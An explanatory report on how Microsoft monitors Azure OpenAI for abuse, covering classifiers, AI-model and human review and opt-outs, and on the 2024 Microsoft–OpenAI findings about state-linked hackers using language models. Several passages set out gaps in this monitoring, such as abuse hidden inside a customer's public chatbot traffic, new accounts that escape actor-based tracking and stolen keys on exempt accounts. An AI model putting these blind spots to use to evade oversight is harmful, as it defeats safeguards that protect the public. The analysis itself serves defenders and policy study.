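# Microsoft's abuse monitoring of Azure OpenAI and its reports on state-linked misuse of AI

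## What Azure OpenAI is and what Microsoft can see

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a service on its cloud computing platform, Azure. Businesses and public bodies use it to build products such as customer-service assistants, document search and coding tools. Much of the text that passes through the service is confidential. Some of it may come from people who want help with fraud or hacking, so Microsoft runs software to detect abuse. In some cases, its employees also read what a customer's users have typed, though certain customers can apply to be exempt from this human review.

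A separate part of the company, Microsoft Threat Intelligence, tracks hacking groups, including some that work for governments. In February 2024 Microsoft began publishing reports on how those groups use AI, the first jointly with OpenAI. Both this work and abuse monitoring raise the question of how much customer text a provider needs to store and read to catch such users.

### The parties and the product names

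An ordinary request involves four parties. OpenAI makes the model, and Microsoft runs it in its own data centres and bills the business customer. That customer, say an insurer, builds a claims assistant on the model, and its policyholders type the questions. Microsoft has a contract with the insurer but no direct relationship with the policyholders, which matters when trying to identify who is misusing a model.

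Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, under an agreement the companies amended in 2026. The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products on any cloud. A person can therefore reach much the same model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's service for developers, or a product that runs on Azure. Azure's abuse monitoring covers only the last of these.

Microsoft Foundry is the Azure platform that now offers Azure OpenAI alongside other companies' models. Its name changed from Azure AI Foundry in Microsoft's contract terms on 1 January 2026, according to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy. Microsoft calls the Foundry models that it sells and supports itself Azure Direct Models, or "Models sold by Azure" on some newer pages. They include every Azure OpenAI model and a selection from developers such as Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and xAI. The newest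 OpenAI models among them, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, became generally available in Foundry on 17 November 2026.

Anthropic's Claude models are available in Foundry but are not Azure Direct Models. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, they run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and no single document describes how long prompts are kept. The commitments described below are for Azure Direct Models and may not apply to Claude.

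### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a policyholder asks the insurer's assistant whether the policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer's application adds its own instructions, and perhaps passages from the policy, and sends all of this text to the insurer's resource in Foundry (a resource is the unit of the service that a customer sets up and pays for). Microsoft calls the whole text the prompt, so a prompt can contain far more than the user typed.

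A content filter checks the prompt and later the completion, which is the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter consists of classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. They rate text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high. If the prompt reaches a level that the filter's settings block, the request fails with an error. If the completion reaches a blocked level, the service withholds it or cuts it short. When an application displays answers piece by piece, the user may see the beginning of an answer before the filter stops the rest.

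Microsoft does not store prompts or completions in order to filter them. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft has chosen to let the request through unfiltered. The response then includes an error message, which the insurer's developers have to look for.

None of the four categories covers hacking. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and for known text or source code in the output. A politely worded request for help with a password-stealing script matches none of these. The model may well refuse it, but because of how OpenAI trained the model, not because of Microsoft's filter.

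Where Microsoft processes a prompt depends on the type of deployment the customer chose. In a standard deployment, Microsoft processes the prompt within the geography the customer specified, though it may move the work between regions inside it. A "DataZone" deployment limits processing to a larger area, such as the United States or the member states of the European Union. Microsoft (2026) also lists an Asia-Pacific zone for the GPT-6.2 models. A "Global" deployment lets Microsoft process the prompt in any geography where it runs that model.

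Microsoft charges more to restrict processing to a smaller area. For shorter prompts to GPT-6.2 Astra, the price per million input tokens (word fragments) is $8.00 on a Global deployment, $8.80 in the US zone and $9.60 in the European or Asia-Pacific zone. At launch, Microsoft offered the two new models only in Global and Data Zone deployments, so a French insurer that wanted them immediately had to accept processing at least anywhere in the EU.

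The deployment type affects where data is processed, but data at rest (data in storage) always stays in the geography the customer designated. Microsoft says this includes the data it stores for abuse monitoring. On a Global deployment, a computer on another continent may process the French insurer's prompt, but any copy Microsoft keeps for reviewers stays in the insurer's chosen geography.

### What remains after the answer

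The model is stateless, meaning it does not keep the prompt or its answer after it responds. Copies of the text can still remain in several other places, for different reasons and under different people's control.

Microsoft holds prompts and completions for possible human review in an abuse-monitoring store. Each geography has a separate store, divided by customer resource. Microsoft controls these stores and does not use them for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring.

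Some product features need to store data to work. When the insurer uses the Responses API or the Threads feature, both of which save message history so that an assistant can draw on earlier conversations, Microsoft keeps the history inside the insurer's own part of Azure. It also keeps the insurer's uploaded files there, along with "stored completions", which are pairs of prompts and answers that a customer collects to test or adapt a model. Microsoft encrypts this material, and the customer can delete it at any time. Features still in preview may not meet all of these conditions.

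Customers can easily confuse abuse-monitoring storage with storage by the features they use. A hospital that has obtained modified abuse monitoring may believe that no prompts remain on Azure, while its chatbot saves every conversation because a developer chose a feature that stores them. Likewise, deleting the message history does not delete copies in the abuse-monitoring store.

To save repeated work, the service can also cache the opening part of a prompt, typically long instructions or documents that many requests share. For the GPT-6.2 models, the cache lasts 30 minutes by default, and customers on Standard deployments can choose 12 hours. Prompts and responses can also end up in the logs that developers use to monitor their applications. Microsoft's *Announcing protected Gen AI content in Azure Monitor Application Insights* (2026) warns that these logs may then contain personal details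 that users put into prompts, by accident or on purpose.

### What Microsoft promises about OpenAI and training

For Azure Direct Models, Microsoft makes two main commitments about prompts and completions. It does not make them available to OpenAI or any other model developer, and nobody uses them to train generative foundation models without the customer's permission or instruction. The second commitment allows fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples to adapt a model, and only that customer can use the adapted model.

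Microsoft can keep the first commitment because it hosts the models on its own servers, with what it describes as "no runtime connections to the model providers". The insurer's prompt never reaches ChatGPT or OpenAI's developer service.

These are a seller's statements about its own systems. Customers can observe little of this directly and rely mainly on the contract, especially Microsoft's data protection addendum. The statements restrict what OpenAI receives and what anyone may train on, but they do not bar Microsoft from examining prompts for abuse, which the same document says it does. If OpenAI cannot see Azure traffic, its investigators cannot look for hackers there, and the job falls to Microsoft and the customer.

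### The rules customers accept

Microsoft measures abuse against its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which binds every customer of its AI services. Version 2.0, of April 2025, requires the insurer to take measures against fraudulent behaviour by its own users, control its application's inputs and outputs, test the application continuously, authenticate users properly and give them a way to report problems. It is sensible to give the insurer these duties, since it is the party that knows who its users are, but what Microsoft can see of an individual wrongdoer may then depend on how well the insurer carries them out.

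The long list of banned uses includes social scoring and non-consensual intimate content. The main clause on cyberattacks prohibits content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns", such as delivering malicious programs or managing the servers through which attackers control infected machines. Other clauses on impersonation and deception would cover most phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). The rules make an exception for customers who produce harmful content to test or improve safety systems. Microsoft may, at its sole discretion, withdraw access from a customer it judges to have broken the rules.

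The code is poorly suited to some kinds of misuse. For example, the content rules don't forbid asking for a summary of a published technical paper, so any objection to a government hacker's request for one has to be based on who is asking and why.

### Starting from the text, or starting from the group

Microsoft accordingly has two ways to find misuse, and they begin at opposite ends.

In content-based detection, which Microsoft calls abuse monitoring, classifiers check prompts and completions for the kinds of harm that the Code of Conduct prohibits, and the system looks for recurring content or behaviour. The categories of harm come from the code's content requirements, so in principle they include malware, which the content filter's four main categories do not. The method can expose users who were previously unknown, but it is weak against requests that look innocent, because a hacker's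 question about a faulty script reads like anyone else's.

Actor-based detection starts with a threat actor, a person or group that carries out hostile cyber activity and that analysts already track under a name. Analysts connect the traces these actors leave across many systems in the accounts they open and the servers they use. When Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) appeared, the company was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of which it classed as nation-state actors. For that publication, its analysts started from infrastructure they had already tied to known groups and shared their findings with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform. With this method, a harmless question can count as evidence because the analysts already have reason to think they know who asked it.

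This method cannot find a group that nobody tracks, and it may temporarily lose a known group that switches to new accounts and servers. On Azure, the method can also miss a hacker who uses the insurer's public chatbot, because the request reaches Microsoft as part of the insurer's traffic and the hacker's own connection may be visible only to the insurer.

With the 2024 publication, Microsoft also said what it would do if it found an identified threat actor using its AI services. It would disrupt the activity, for instance by disabling accounts or ending service. If it saw the group using another company's AI, it would notify that company and share the relevant data. It also said it would exchange information with others in the field and tell the public, "as appropriate", what it had found and done, which lets Microsoft decide which cases to disclose.

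### How Microsoft names hacking groups

The group names in these publications follow a weather scheme that Microsoft (2023) introduced to replace one based on chemical elements, trees and volcanoes. The second word indicates a group's country or motive. Blizzard stands for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea, and Tempest for financially motivated groups. The first word distinguishes groups that share the same second word. Forest Blizzard, for example, is the Russian group that other security companies call APT28 or Fancy Bear.

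Storm, followed by four digits, is a temporary label for a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet fully identified. Before giving a group a full name, Microsoft wants to know its infrastructure, tools, victims and motive, and to have high confidence about its origin or identity. Some Storm labels last for years. A group can keep the label even when Microsoft has linked it to a country, as with Storm-2603, listed under China, and Storm-0156, listed under Pakistan.

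Attribution to a state is a judgement that analysts make with a degree of confidence, not a court finding. Microsoft defines nation-state actors as operators who act on behalf of a state-aligned programme or at its direction, whether they seek intelligence, money or revenge. Calling a group a nation-state actor is therefore a stronger claim than saying where it comes from. Microsoft lists Sangria Tempest under Ukraine and Storm-2657 under the United States, both as financially motivated, and neither entry implies that a government is behind the group.

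## How Azure finds and reviews suspected abuse, and how customers opt out of human review

Abuse monitoring has four steps: classifying content, scoring patterns of use, reviewing what looks suspicious, and notifying or acting against the customer. An AI model normally does the reviewing, and Microsoft employees read prompts only in some cases.

### From a flagged prompt to a suspended account

In the first step, classifiers rate harmful text and images by severity, much as the content filter does. Microsoft uses these ratings to look for patterns across a customer's requests, whereas the filter acts on one request at a time.

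Classifiers alone would raise too many false alarms, because abuse is rare. Microsoft's pages give no thresholds or error rates for abuse monitoring, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive. A classifier catches 90 of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, or about 5,000. More than 98% of the roughly 5,090 flags are then false, so if Microsoft suspended a customer over every flag, it would almost always be wrong.

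Azure scores patterns of use to help find suspected abuse. The score rises when harmful content is frequent or severe, and when behavior suggests intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. It also takes trends and urgency into account. A novelist who submits one violent scene should therefore score much lower than an account that keeps attempting jailbreaks.

This helps more when abuse makes up a larger share of an account's requests. With the same invented error rates, if a fraudster with an Azure account sends 1,000 requests, 100 of them abusive, the classifier flags about 95. It flags about 5 for an honest customer of the same size, so the fraudster stands out. If a hacker instead sends 10 abusive requests through the insurer's public claims assistant, which handles 100,000 requests, the classifier flags 9 of the hacker's requests and about 500 harmless ones. Nobody would notice the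 extra 9 unless they were unusually severe.

The insurer's case is realistic because Microsoft analyses abuse for each customer resource, not for each person using the customer's application. Microsoft has offered customers a tool, separate from abuse monitoring, that scores their individual users, but it works only if the customer sends a user identifier with each request.

Microsoft then reviews a sample of the flagged prompts and completions. By default, an AI model, such as a large language model, does this by checking whether the earlier steps' results were correct. Microsoft says the abuse-monitoring system doesn't store the text for this automated review, and that nobody uses the text to train models.

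In the same invented example, suppose the AI model reviews all 5,090 flagged requests, clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real abuse. About 330 requests remain, few enough for a small team to read. Of these, 81 are abusive, so the share of real abuse rises from under 2% to about a quarter. But review can't recover the 10 abusive requests that the classifier missed, and in this example the model wrongly clears another 9.

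Microsoft employees may review suspected abuse when the AI model isn't confident enough about a complex case, or when automated review isn't available. They follow preset guidelines to confirm or correct the finding. Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens, so customers can't work out how likely it is that someone will read their prompts.

Microsoft employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern. The second condition is broader because a pattern may include prompts that are harmless when read alone. According to Microsoft, reviewers look up individual requests by their ID numbers. They must use Secure Access Workstations, which are locked-down computers for sensitive work, and a team manager must approve access when they need it.

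For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there. Microsoft's page has no such rule for other places, so a hospital in London or Zurich has no equivalent promise about where reviewers are located, even though its stored prompts stay in the geography it chose.

If the review confirms enough abuse to cross Microsoft's threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer can usually explain the behaviour, or fix it and prevent it from recurring, but Microsoft may not offer that chance when abuse is severe or recurring. If the customer doesn't deal with the problem, or the abuse is serious enough, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access. The insurer could then lose the claims assistant for every policyholder because of one user, whom it may have to identify from its own records.

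AI review is a fairly recent addition to this process. In an older description, Microsoft called the third step "Human Review and Decision", and flagged content went directly to an authorised employee. Microsoft added the information about AI review on 18 November 2024, according to its change log. On 3 October 2025 it expanded the document from Azure OpenAI to all Azure Direct Models and clarified what it says about severe or recurring abuse. These dates are for changes to the documentation, and Microsoft may have changed its practice earlier.

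### How long Microsoft keeps prompts, and what it says about authorities

Many accounts of Azure OpenAI say that Microsoft stores prompts for up to 30 days, which was once the official limit. *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (Mackie, 2023) quotes Microsoft's statement that it stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, except for customers approved to turn off abuse monitoring.

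Microsoft's current data page gives no retention period. It still stated a 30-day limit in September 2024, according to a customer who later asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer site why that sentence had been removed. Singh (2025), answering as a Microsoft employee in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, said the limit was still up to 30 days. That is some evidence of Microsoft's practice in February 2025, but a forum answer is a poor basis for a promise to patients or clients, so a customer that needs a fixed limit would do better to get one in writing.

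The current page is also less clear about how much Microsoft stores. In 2023 Microsoft said it kept all prompts. It now describes a store of prompts and completions for human review and limits what reviewers can open, but it doesn't say whether the store includes unflagged text. Customers who haven't opted out can't safely assume that Microsoft keeps only flagged prompts.

A court or police force might ask for anything Microsoft stores. The data page doesn't say when Microsoft would pass prompts to authorities, or whether reviewers report suspected crimes. It refers customers to the data protection addendum. Elsewhere, Microsoft says it treats model inputs and outputs as customer content, with the same protection as documents and email. This suggests that Microsoft would handle an official demand for prompts as it would a demand for a company's email. It is still unclear whether Microsoft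 would volunteer a prompt that its reviewer found alarming.

### What modified abuse monitoring changes

Some customers can avoid the storage and human review by applying for modified abuse monitoring. Applicants must be customers or partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and must meet further requirements. Customers use a separate form to apply to turn content filters partly or fully off, and approval for one doesn't include the other.

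This is an odd way to decide who gets more privacy, because a small clinic may handle records as sensitive as a large hospital's but can't apply if it has no account team and isn't in an eligible programme. The rule does mean Microsoft knows something about the organisations it exempts, which makes it harder for a criminal to open an account and immediately opt out.

Microsoft also warns, in an April 2026 version of its abuse-monitoring page, that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning abuse monitoring off. The warning isn't in the July 2025 version, and Microsoft doesn't name the models or the criteria. When GPT-6 Astra came to Foundry in September 2026, Microsoft first offered it through a Limited Access Program, but that programme controls who may use the model, not who may opt out of monitoring.

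Once Microsoft approves a customer's request to opt out of human review, it stops storing the customer's prompts and completions for that purpose, and its employees stop reviewing them. Software, including AI models, may still check text as it passes through the service. Microsoft still notifies the customer about suspected abuse and can still restrict the customer's access. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again, to lower the risk of slower service or suspension later.

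Approved customers can check that the storage is off. In the Azure portal, they select the subscription that contains their Foundry resource, open the resource's Overview page and click "JSON View", which shows the resource's settings as text. The list of capabilities should include "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Azure's command-line tool gives the same information.

Microsoft displays the "ContentLogging" entry only when storage for abuse monitoring is off, and the entry is only Microsoft's own report of the setting. A customer who doesn't find it can conclude that the exemption isn't active there, even though no value of "true" appears. Approval applies to a particular subscription, so a company with several needs to check each one.

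When Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it stops storing that customer's data for abuse monitoring, but features such as the Responses API can still save data. So can batch processing, which holds a customer's requests until computing capacity is free. Features in preview may follow different privacy rules, including for abuse monitoring. People often describe modified abuse monitoring as "zero data retention", meaning that Microsoft stores nothing, and one answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site wrongly equates the two. The answer is right that customers have to apply for modified abuse monitoring and can't turn it on themselves in the portal.

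OpenAI's developer service offers its own version of modified abuse monitoring and a separate option called Zero Data Retention. Both keep customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, except for some images and files. Zero Data Retention also overrides a developer's request to save responses from OpenAI's two main text interfaces. Azure's arrangement has no such override, so an Azure customer that wants to store nothing has to avoid every feature that stores data and make sure its developers do too.

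### Reasons to opt out, and what it costs

The best reason to opt out is that the customer may have no right to let Microsoft read the text. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and a law firm's may contain confidential information from clients. Microsoft says the opt-out is for customers with highly sensitive or confidential data, and for those who object to the storage and human review or have no authority to agree to them.

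Some customers haven't realised that Microsoft employees might review their data. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) described how Casey Flaherty had assumed that relying on Microsoft for AI was the same as relying on it for cloud storage. After reading the terms, Flaherty concluded, "I was wrong." Access controls such as locked-down computers and manager approval make it less likely that a reviewer will misuse a client's file, but an outsider still reads it, which may itself breach a duty in some professions.

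The same customers may also be more likely to trigger a review. Psychiatric notes discuss self-harm, and a prosecutor's files describe assaults. Classifiers that detect such subjects will probably flag a good deal of legitimate work, so the people with the strongest reasons to object to human review could be subject to it most often.

But a human reviewer could also be useful in these cases. Microsoft warns that without human review "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", and that customers should be ready to respond to notices if they want to avoid an interruption. Less accurate detection could mean missed abuse or more false accusations. In the invented example, about 250 of the 330 requests left after AI review were false alarms. A Microsoft employee could have recognised that a note about self-harm came from a clinic. Under modified abuse monitoring, no employee reads the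 note, so the clinic has to explain it after receiving a notice.

Missed abuse also harms people other than the customer. Microsoft assesses the customer when it grants the exemption, but it can't assess whoever later steals that customer's access key. The Storm-2139 case showed that key theft is a real problem. An exempt account could be especially useful to a thief because Microsoft has no stored prompts to review when it suspects abuse.

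Opting out of human review seems reasonable for a hospital whose staff log in under their own names and whose security team watches for misuse, because the hospital can do much of the checking itself. The case is weaker for a public chatbot with anonymous users. Microsoft publishes no figures on how much accuracy drops without human review, so customers can't tell how much detection they lose by opting out.

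### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict with Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across many requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. It announced the system on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Its existing safety checks for Zero Data Retention customers judged each interaction separately. OpenAI argued that some serious risks show up only over several interactions, such as when someone keeps probing a model's safeguards, divides the work among accounts or disguises a threat as routine research.

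The system compares new prompts with earlier ones, so the earlier ones must be stored. In the Zero Data Retention version, the customer keeps them on storage it controls. OpenAI's software examines related interactions and sends OpenAI a limited signal giving the type and severity of any suspected misuse. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate in its own systems. If it appeals, it may show OpenAI the relevant text.

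OpenAI's documentation also describes Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off". Under this arrangement, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI reserves the right to move particular customers to this arrangement for particular models, with advance written notice. It can also impose a stricter arrangement, Safety Retention, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

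| Arrangement | Where prompts remain for abuse checks | Who or what can examine them |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | Microsoft's abuse-monitoring store | AI models, then authorised Microsoft employees in some cases |
| Azure, modified abuse monitoring | Nowhere; checks happen as text passes through | Software only |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Software; OpenAI's staff see only the alert's type and severity |
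| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Software; people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged content | Software, and OpenAI's staff for flagged content |

If OpenAI's software flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under all of its arrangements, including Zero Data Retention. OpenAI says that it and other providers of frontier models have a legal duty to report apparent cases. Microsoft's pages on modified abuse monitoring don't mention a similar exception, but that doesn't mean Microsoft has no duty to report.

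Private Safety Processing appeals to a law firm because no OpenAI employee ordinarily reads its files. Software still reads them, and the firm has to trust OpenAI's account of what that software sends back. Mistakes are also hard to catch, because an OpenAI employee who sees only a high-severity malware alert can't tell whether the customer is a criminal or a security company. The customer can clear this up by sharing the text, but a criminal has every reason to refuse. OpenAI would then have to decide from the alert alone, much as Microsoft does with customers who have opted out of human review.

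Anthropic, by contrast, at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Only a small group of approved people could review the data, and a tamper-proof log recorded each review, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). Anthropic soon relented for eligible business customers using Fable 5 while it prepared its own automated system.

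Microsoft's Azure documents describe nothing equivalent to Private Safety Processing. Microsoft automatically checks an approved Azure customer's text as it passes through, but doesn't offer to search an encrypted history that the customer controls. Customers who buy an OpenAI model through Azure don't get OpenAI's privacy options, because Microsoft runs the model and applies its own rules. A law firm that wants its past prompts checked for patterns without anyone at the provider reading them would have to use OpenAI's own service.

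## The February 2024 report on five state-affiliated groups

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five hacking groups using OpenAI's models and closed their accounts. Microsoft linked two of the groups to China and the others to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft published a profile of each group, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) covers the same cases more briefly. Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, told Reuters (2024) that the announcement was one of the first times, perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers used its technology.

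### How the companies found the accounts

Microsoft's analysts gave OpenAI leads from infrastructure they had already tied to known groups, and OpenAI searched its own platform for misuse. Neither company explains what a typical lead contained. It might have been just the IP address of a server that Microsoft knew a group controlled and that someone had used to log in to ChatGPT.

OpenAI then had to work out what the accounts were for. It says its investigators use several methods, including running its own models to pursue leads, study how adversaries use the platform and assess what they want. Both companies describe what the groups asked about, sometimes in detail. Nobody could learn that from a server address, so a person or software must have examined the text of the conversations.

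Neither company credits Azure's abuse monitoring or human review with any of the discoveries. The accounts OpenAI says it closed were OpenAI accounts. Microsoft says the companies disabled each group's "accounts and assets", which could include accounts on Microsoft services, but it mentions Azure OpenAI only in citing the service's code of conduct. The case is therefore good evidence for actor-based detection but provides no evidence about whether Microsoft's reviewers catch hackers on Azure.

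### What the groups asked for

| Group | Country and link | Usual targets | What it asked the models for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia; military intelligence (GRU) | Defence, transport, government, energy, IT and non-governmental organisations | Research on satellites and radar; basic scripting | Accounts disabled |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Experts on North Korea | Names of experts and think tanks; text probably meant for phishing; explanations of published software flaws; basic scripting | Accounts disabled |
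| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran; probably the Revolutionary Guard | Defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology | Phishing emails; app and web code; ways to avoid detection | Accounts disabled |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Government, universities, communications, energy and IT, mainly in Asia and France; opponents of China's policies | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; commands for use inside a hacked system | Accounts disabled |
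| Salmon Typhoon | China | US defence contractors, government agencies and cryptography companies | Public information on intelligence agencies and prominent people; translation of technical papers; coding help; ways to hide programs | Accounts disabled; the model had refused some coding requests |

Much of this was ordinary work. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Tom Burt, then Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters. Forest Blizzard wanted help with handling files and running several tasks at once. Emerald Sleet asked about Follina, an already public flaw in a Windows support tool. Microsoft compares Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine.

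Other requests would look suspicious from anyone. Crimson Sandstorm sought help with an email made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and with another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also asked how to disable antivirus software. A good classifier might catch these requests without knowing who sent them, but a question about radar would not look suspicious on its own.

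Microsoft and OpenAI sometimes describe the same activity differently. OpenAI says Crimson Sandstorm researched common ways malware could escape detection, whereas Microsoft says the group tried to get help developing code for that purpose, which is more serious. Both may be true, and without the prompts an outsider can't tell how far the group got.

Microsoft saw Salmon Typhoon ask for help with code that might have had a malicious purpose, and the model declined. This is the only refusal in the five profiles. Microsoft does not say what the code was for or whether the group got help by rewording its request. The refusal shows that the model's training worked at least once, but not how often it failed. Microsoft is also vague about whether the model wrote the phishing emails that Crimson Sandstorm wanted.

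### Nine labels for MITRE's catalogues

Microsoft also proposed a common vocabulary for this kind of misuse. It addressed the proposal to MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Security teams use both to describe attacks in the same terms. Microsoft's appendix lists nine labels, each beginning with "LLM", for large language model.

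| Microsoft's label | Meaning | Groups whose profiles include it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses | All except Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving short programs | All five |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating or writing messages to win over or deceive targets | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
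| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating or refining the harmful code that an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making hostile activity blend in with normal traffic | Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around controls such as two-factor authentication | None |
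| LLM-advised resource development | Developing or modifying tools and planning operations | None |

Four of the nine labels, including some of the most alarming, have no example in the profiles. Microsoft says the list also draws on "other potential misuse of AI", so it may include things the five groups did not do.

The appendix also lacks two labels that Microsoft uses in the profiles. One is "LLM-refined operational command techniques", which it applies to both Chinese groups for requests about controlling a system or hiding things on it. The other is "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation", which it applies to Salmon Typhoon for translating computing terms and papers. Microsoft calls the appendix a full list, so the omissions were probably an editing mistake, but anyone who relied on the appendix alone would miss two uses that Microsoft had seen.

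MITRE took up the idea in a simpler form, adding a single technique to ATT&CK for attackers who obtain access to generative AI tools. It appeared in version 15, which MITRE's *Updates* (2024) dates to 23 April 2024. MITRE cited both Microsoft and OpenAI in the entry and said the tools might help with reconnaissance, scripting, phishing and payloads. A single technique seems more sensible than nine separate labels, since a phishing email is still phishing if a model wrote it.

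MITRE later added a separate entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), on using AI for research before an attack. One example is Kimsuky, another name for Emerald Sleet, which used models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts. MITRE warns that the target of an attack can't see most of this activity. The AI provider is therefore one of the few parties that could notice it.

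### What the companies concluded

Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet seen any "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from the groups' use of AI. Microsoft thought the attackers were using AI as another productivity tool, and it had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely.

OpenAI said GPT-4, then its leading model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what was already possible with public tools that didn't use AI. It based this on earlier tests with outside security experts, and said the five groups' behaviour was consistent with the results. That behaviour alone couldn't have proved the claim, because hackers who are still trying out a new tool may not be getting the most from it.

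These conclusions applied to the models of 2023 and are now out of date. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had found attackers using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations.

### The four principles

Alongside the profiles, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hacking groups, organised cybercriminals and groups that run sustained influence campaigns, which it calls "advanced persistent manipulators".

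Under these principles, Microsoft would act against such groups on its own AI services, notify other AI companies and share information. Companies that received a notice could check the finding and act under their own policies. Microsoft would also tell the public about the nature and extent of the misuse and its own response, but only "as appropriate". OpenAI similarly promised to inform the public "when warranted". Neither company set a timetable or said which figures it would publish.

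Burt told Reuters that Microsoft didn't want the groups it tracked to have this technology, whether or not they had broken the law or the terms of service. This approach fills the gap in the code of conduct's content rules by letting Microsoft close an account because of who the user is, even if the requests are harmless.

The ban didn't cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so Salmon Typhoon could presumably have searched there for answers to many of the same questions. Burt defended the stricter treatment of AI by saying it was "both new and incredibly powerful". That is hard to reconcile with the companies' finding that the groups had gained little from it. The stricter treatment makes more sense as a precaution against what later models might do.

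### How far outsiders can rely on the findings

Microsoft says the profiles are a sample of the activity it observed, chosen to represent the techniques the security industry most needed to track. That is a reasonable way to choose examples, but readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse was or which country's hackers used AI most.

The companies also gave no numbers, and Burt and Rotsted declined to tell Reuters how much activity there had been or how many accounts the companies had suspended. Forest Blizzard's reported use of a language model could therefore have ranged from one officer asking a dozen questions to a whole unit using it every day.

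The finding that the groups did nothing new covers only what Microsoft and OpenAI could see. The search could have missed hackers who had switched to new accounts and servers, and they may have had the most to hide. A group may also spread its work over several companies' models. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that in such cases investigators get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model.

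Outsiders also can't check whether a particular OpenAI account belonged to a particular group, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the prompts, account details or server addresses needed to test the link. Other security companies track the same groups under different names, which independently supports the groups' existence and usual targets, but not their connection to the accounts. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is some evidence for the attribution, but it isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI was following Microsoft's leads.

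Much of Microsoft's interpretation depends on this attribution. For example, Microsoft says Charcoal Typhoon's translation requests were "likely to establish connections or manipulate targets". The same requests from a student would not suggest that purpose. Microsoft's reading is plausible given the group's history, but if it attributed the account to the wrong people, the requests would no longer be a reason for suspicion.

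Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for China's embassy in the United States, told Reuters that China opposed "groundless smears and accusations" and supported the safe and controllable use of AI. Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials didn't immediately respond. More than a year later, Iran's mission to the United Nations denied responsibility for cyberattacks on the United States in a statement to the Associated Press (2025), but it was responding to a different Microsoft report. Neither reply addressed the evidence about particular accounts, which the companies hadn't published.

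### Why publish, and what critics said

Microsoft acknowledged that it was describing "early-stage, incremental moves", but said it wanted to expose them and tell other defenders how it was blocking them. OpenAI added that the habits of the most sophisticated attackers may later spread to others. Both are fair reasons to publish minor cases, since defenders would otherwise hear about AI misuse only after a serious attack.

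Some security specialists were unimpressed. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, an Associated Press report (Bajak, 2024), quoted Amit Yoran, the head of the security company Tenable: "Of course bad actors are using large-language models". He thought this had been inevitable since "Pandora's Box was opened". Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T, thought the threat might not be obvious yet but expected language models to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military hackers.

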